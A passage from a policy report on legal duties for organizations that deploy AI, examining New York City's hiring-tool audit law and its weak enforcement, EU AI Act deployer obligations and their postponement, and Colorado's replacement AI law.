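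Enforcement remains the main difficulty. If OCR looked for the signature only after a large breach, most clinics could skip the review without consequences. A clinic already needs a contract with its storage company, so the law could require the company to ask for the reviewer's name before accepting patient records. The manager could still open a consumer account without mentioning patients, but a clinic that used a proper medical service could no longer skip the review unnoticed.

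## Duties of deployers: New York's hiring law and the EU AI Act

Unlike the personal data rules, some newer laws put duties specifically on organizations that use AI. New York City's Local Law 144 has been in force long enough to show how such duties work in practice. It covers biased hiring tools, which can keep people out of jobs but don't help anyone steal pay or grow a pathogen, as dual-use expertise can. The law is still useful evidence on enforcement because academic researchers have checked how employers respond to it and state auditors have checked what the city does about violations.

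### What New York employers must do

Since July 2023, New York City employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion have had three main duties, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They must have an independent auditor test the tool every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, publish a summary of the results on their website, and tell candidates that they use the tool.

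The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.7. US discrimination law has a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 deserves investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. The city hoped that publicity would push employers toward fairer tools.

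But publishing a low ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination suit. The city's fines are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that lasts a year costs at most $547,500. A discrimination case can cost much more. An employer with bad results may therefore risk less by hiding them than by obeying the law.

### A search of 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for these audits and notices in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might, and the researchers then verified what the students found.

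| Employers | Number searched | Published an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both. Most of the sample came from companies that hire Cornell graduates or offer many internships, so it reveals little about restaurants or warehouses. The researchers also drew the sample from a pool that included employers whose audits they had already found, which may have raised the count.

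A missing audit doesn't prove a violation. The employer may not use such a tool, or may have put the audit on a page the students didn't find. It may email its notices only to applicants, and the students didn't apply. It may also have concluded that the law doesn't cover its tool. An outsider can't distinguish these cases from deliberate concealment, and the researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". They could count the employers that complied but couldn't determine how many were required to.

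When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. The law changed that employer's behavior, but nobody knows whether applicants benefited, because human recruiters can also be biased. No law makes employers publish their recruiters' selection rates, so the two can't be compared.

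The audits that employers did publish looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that level. Several said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. These recollections aren't measurements, but they fit employers' incentive to hide bad results.

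### Employers decide whether the law applies

The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Coverage therefore depends on how the employer makes decisions as well as on the software.

Suppose two employers use the same program to score résumés. One gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and an interview and a writing test 30% each. The other weights all three equally. Only the first employer needs an audit, although the program has the same biases in both places. The second employer's written policy may also not describe what happens in practice. A recruiter with 600 applications might read only the 50 that the program ranked highest, so the score would decide the outcome for the other 550.

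Applicants can't see how an employer weighs the score. New York's law gives them no formal way to challenge an employer's view that the law doesn't apply to it, and they can't sue over a missing audit. One employer in the study published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law didn't cover its tool.

The narrow definition sensibly rewards employers that treat the score as a minor factor, since they expose applicants to less of the tool's bias. *Null Compliance* nevertheless recommends covering any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. This would burden some employers that barely look at the scores, but an inspector could usually tell whether a system is covered by reading the vendor's product description. A rule requiring approval only for security changes based on AI advice would have the same weakness as New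 York's.

The law also leaves out the companies that make the tools. Most employers lease them, and a city has little power over a software company based elsewhere. Employers know how they use the tools, but usually neither they nor their auditors can examine the underlying models and training data. A duty that falls only on deployers will often require them to test something they can't fully inspect.

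### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the state auditors interviewed officials, examined complaint records and made test calls to the city's 311 hotline. The auditors also repeated the department's review of 32 companies that had published bias audits.

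The department had found one problem at those 32 companies. The state auditors found at least 17 potential ones, including some with the quality of the audits and the independence of the people who did them. DLA Piper reports that the department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The hotline did no better, as the city misrouted 75% of the test calls so that they never reached the department, and told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of the violation. Real complaints were very rare. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by a company that sells IT services, puts the total at two in two years.

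The 17 potential violations don't establish a citywide rate. Nobody has confirmed them, and all 32 companies reviewed had at least published something. The review would have missed any employer that hid its audit, which is the kind of employer the law most needs to reach.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources forced it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations fully and one in part, promising clearer instructions for complaints, better training and closer reviews of published audits. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, set up a process for finding unreported violations, or fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but they report both the city's promises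 and its refusals.

The city's claim about widespread violations is weak, because two complaints would be reassuring only if applicants knew when a tool had scored them and could reach the right office. When a lawyer cites an invented case, the opposing side has the filing and can check it, but a rejected applicant may never learn that the employer used software.

The department may have had more power than it used. *Null Compliance* states that the law gives the department no authority to investigate on its own initiative, while Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows such investigations but the department rarely conducts them. The department's reply blamed a lack of resources, which supports the later account.

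### What the EU requires of deployers

The EU AI Act puts broader duties on deployers, but most of them apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 26 contains the main duties. The examples below apply them to an employer that uses hiring software.

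| Duty | Example | Evidence an inspector could request |
|---|---|---|
| **Follow the provider's instructions** | The employer doesn't use a tool made for sales jobs to select nurses | The instructions and the job postings |
| **Assign competent people to oversee the system** | A trained recruiter has the authority to overrule the ranking | Training records and past decisions |
| **Monitor the system, and suspend it and report if it appears to pose a risk** | The employer notices that the tool rejects nearly all older applicants, stops using it and alerts the provider and the authorities | Reports and correspondence |
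| **Keep the system's logs for at least six months, if it controls them** | The employer saves the scores the tool gave | The logs |
| **Inform the people affected** | Applicants learn that AI is helping to choose among them | The notices |

The oversight duty is a reliance rule. It requires the overseer to have competence, training, authority and support, though Article 26 doesn't define how much of each. The logs could help an inspector check whether the oversight was real. For example, if they showed that a recruiter approved 4,000 rankings at two seconds each, the employer would have trouble claiming that anyone had reviewed them.

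These duties would probably not apply to the payroll clerk who asks a general chatbot for security advice, because the Act classifies systems largely by their intended purpose and nobody built or adapted the chatbot for a high-risk use. Article 4 did cover the clerk's employer, since it required every deployer to ensure that its staff knew enough about AI. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this to a duty to take measures that support such knowledge, because legislators thought the stricter version burdened small companies too much. *AI Omnibus* (2026), from the civil liberties nonprofit ECNL, warns that staff may lack the skill or confidence to challenge an AI system's decisions. Deployers of high-risk systems must still assign trained overseers, so the change matters more for ordinary tools like the clerk's chatbot.

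### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can also become subject to the heavier duties of a provider, which include technical documentation and a formal assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens if the deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

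An employer could do the last of these without writing any code, by having a general-purpose chatbot rank job applicants. The chatbot's maker would then have to share documentation, disclose known failures and give the employer access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. It can do that with a sentence in its terms. The employer would then have a provider's duties but little of the information needed to meet them, so it would be better off buying a product made for hiring.

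The EU AI Act avoids much of New York's problem by basing duties on a system's purpose, so an employer can't escape them just by giving a score slightly less weight. But the Act leaves its own gap by letting providers decide that some systems in sensitive fields pose no significant risk and so are not high-risk. Providers must document that decision and register the system in a public database. The European Commission wanted to drop the registration, but the Parliament and the member states kept it. According to ECNL, the final text removes two useful items from the database, the provider's justification and the list of countries where the system is available. Authorities can still demand the full assessment, and outsiders will at least have a list of exempted systems to question, which New Yorkers lack.

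The database doesn't exist yet. Henning (2026), in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, reports that the Commission now expects to open it in the second half of 2027.

### Models first, deployers later

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to examine general-purpose AI models and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to start the same day, but the July regulation postponed them to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the existing duties on general-purpose models stayed in place.

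According to the regulation, the delay was needed mainly because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise them, and starting on time would have raised costs too much. These are real difficulties, since companies can't follow unfinished standards or get answers from authorities that don't exist yet. The shortage of assessors that stopped the Pentagon's inspections was a similar problem.

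The number of organizations involved also helps explain the order. Relatively few companies make general-purpose models, and the Commission alone supervises them. Hospitals, banks, schools and employers across the EU deploy high-risk systems, and most answer to national authorities. Enforcing rules for deployers first requires many more inspectors and much more guidance, so these rules take longer to introduce. They may still prevent harms that rules on models would miss.

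The critics don't deny that the standards were late. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which summarizes a joint analysis by several civil society groups, argues that the Commission should have supplied guidance and resources instead of reopening the law. It also argues that the Commission did no proper impact assessment and that companies will now treat the period before a law applies as a second chance to weaken it. In Euronews (2025), the head of the European consumer organization BEUC described the original proposal as deregulation that almost exclusively benefits large technology companies. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the delay and asked for bolder changes.

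The Commission originally proposed to start the duties once standards and guidance were available. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that legislators chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but if the standards were late again, they would have good grounds to request another postponement.

Some systems may escape the duties for much longer. ECNL points out that the Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design changes significantly, and expects providers to rush products out before the deadline. A single unit is enough to qualify, so a vendor that lawfully sells a hiring tool to one employer in November 2027 can still sell the same design in 2029 without meeting the new requirements. Most software changes often, so how long the exemption lasts will depend on which updates regulators count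 as significant.

The same regulation bans the sale of AI systems that foreseeably produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards such as filters and refusal training. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make such material. Providers therefore have a new duty to control their systems' outputs, while most deployers of high-risk systems have more time to comply with their own duties.

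### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado went beyond a delay and repealed its duties for deployers before they took effect. Its 2024 AI Act would have required deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care, manage risks and assess each system's impact every year. According to Byte Back (2026), the main objections were that the law covered too much, burdened local businesses and left them unsure how to comply.

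Legislators first moved the start date of Colorado's AI Act from February to June 30, 2026. A federal lawsuit then challenged the law, and the state's attorney general said he would not enforce it while a replacement was on the way, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also mentions pressure from the Trump administration, which wants to override state AI laws, and the EU's agreement in May to delay its own rules. A bipartisan committee of legislators recommended a narrower law, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14.

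Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. It drops the earlier act's duty of care and yearly assessments but still requires notice, recordkeeping and human review. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a pending challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it.

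The change makes compliance cheaper, but companies no longer have to look for problems before they use a tool. The attorney general will be able to inspect the records they must keep. But the term "materially influence" could leave companies nearly as much discretion as New York's definition does. A company that decides its tool has no material influence will send no notice, and the people it turns down will have little reason to complain.
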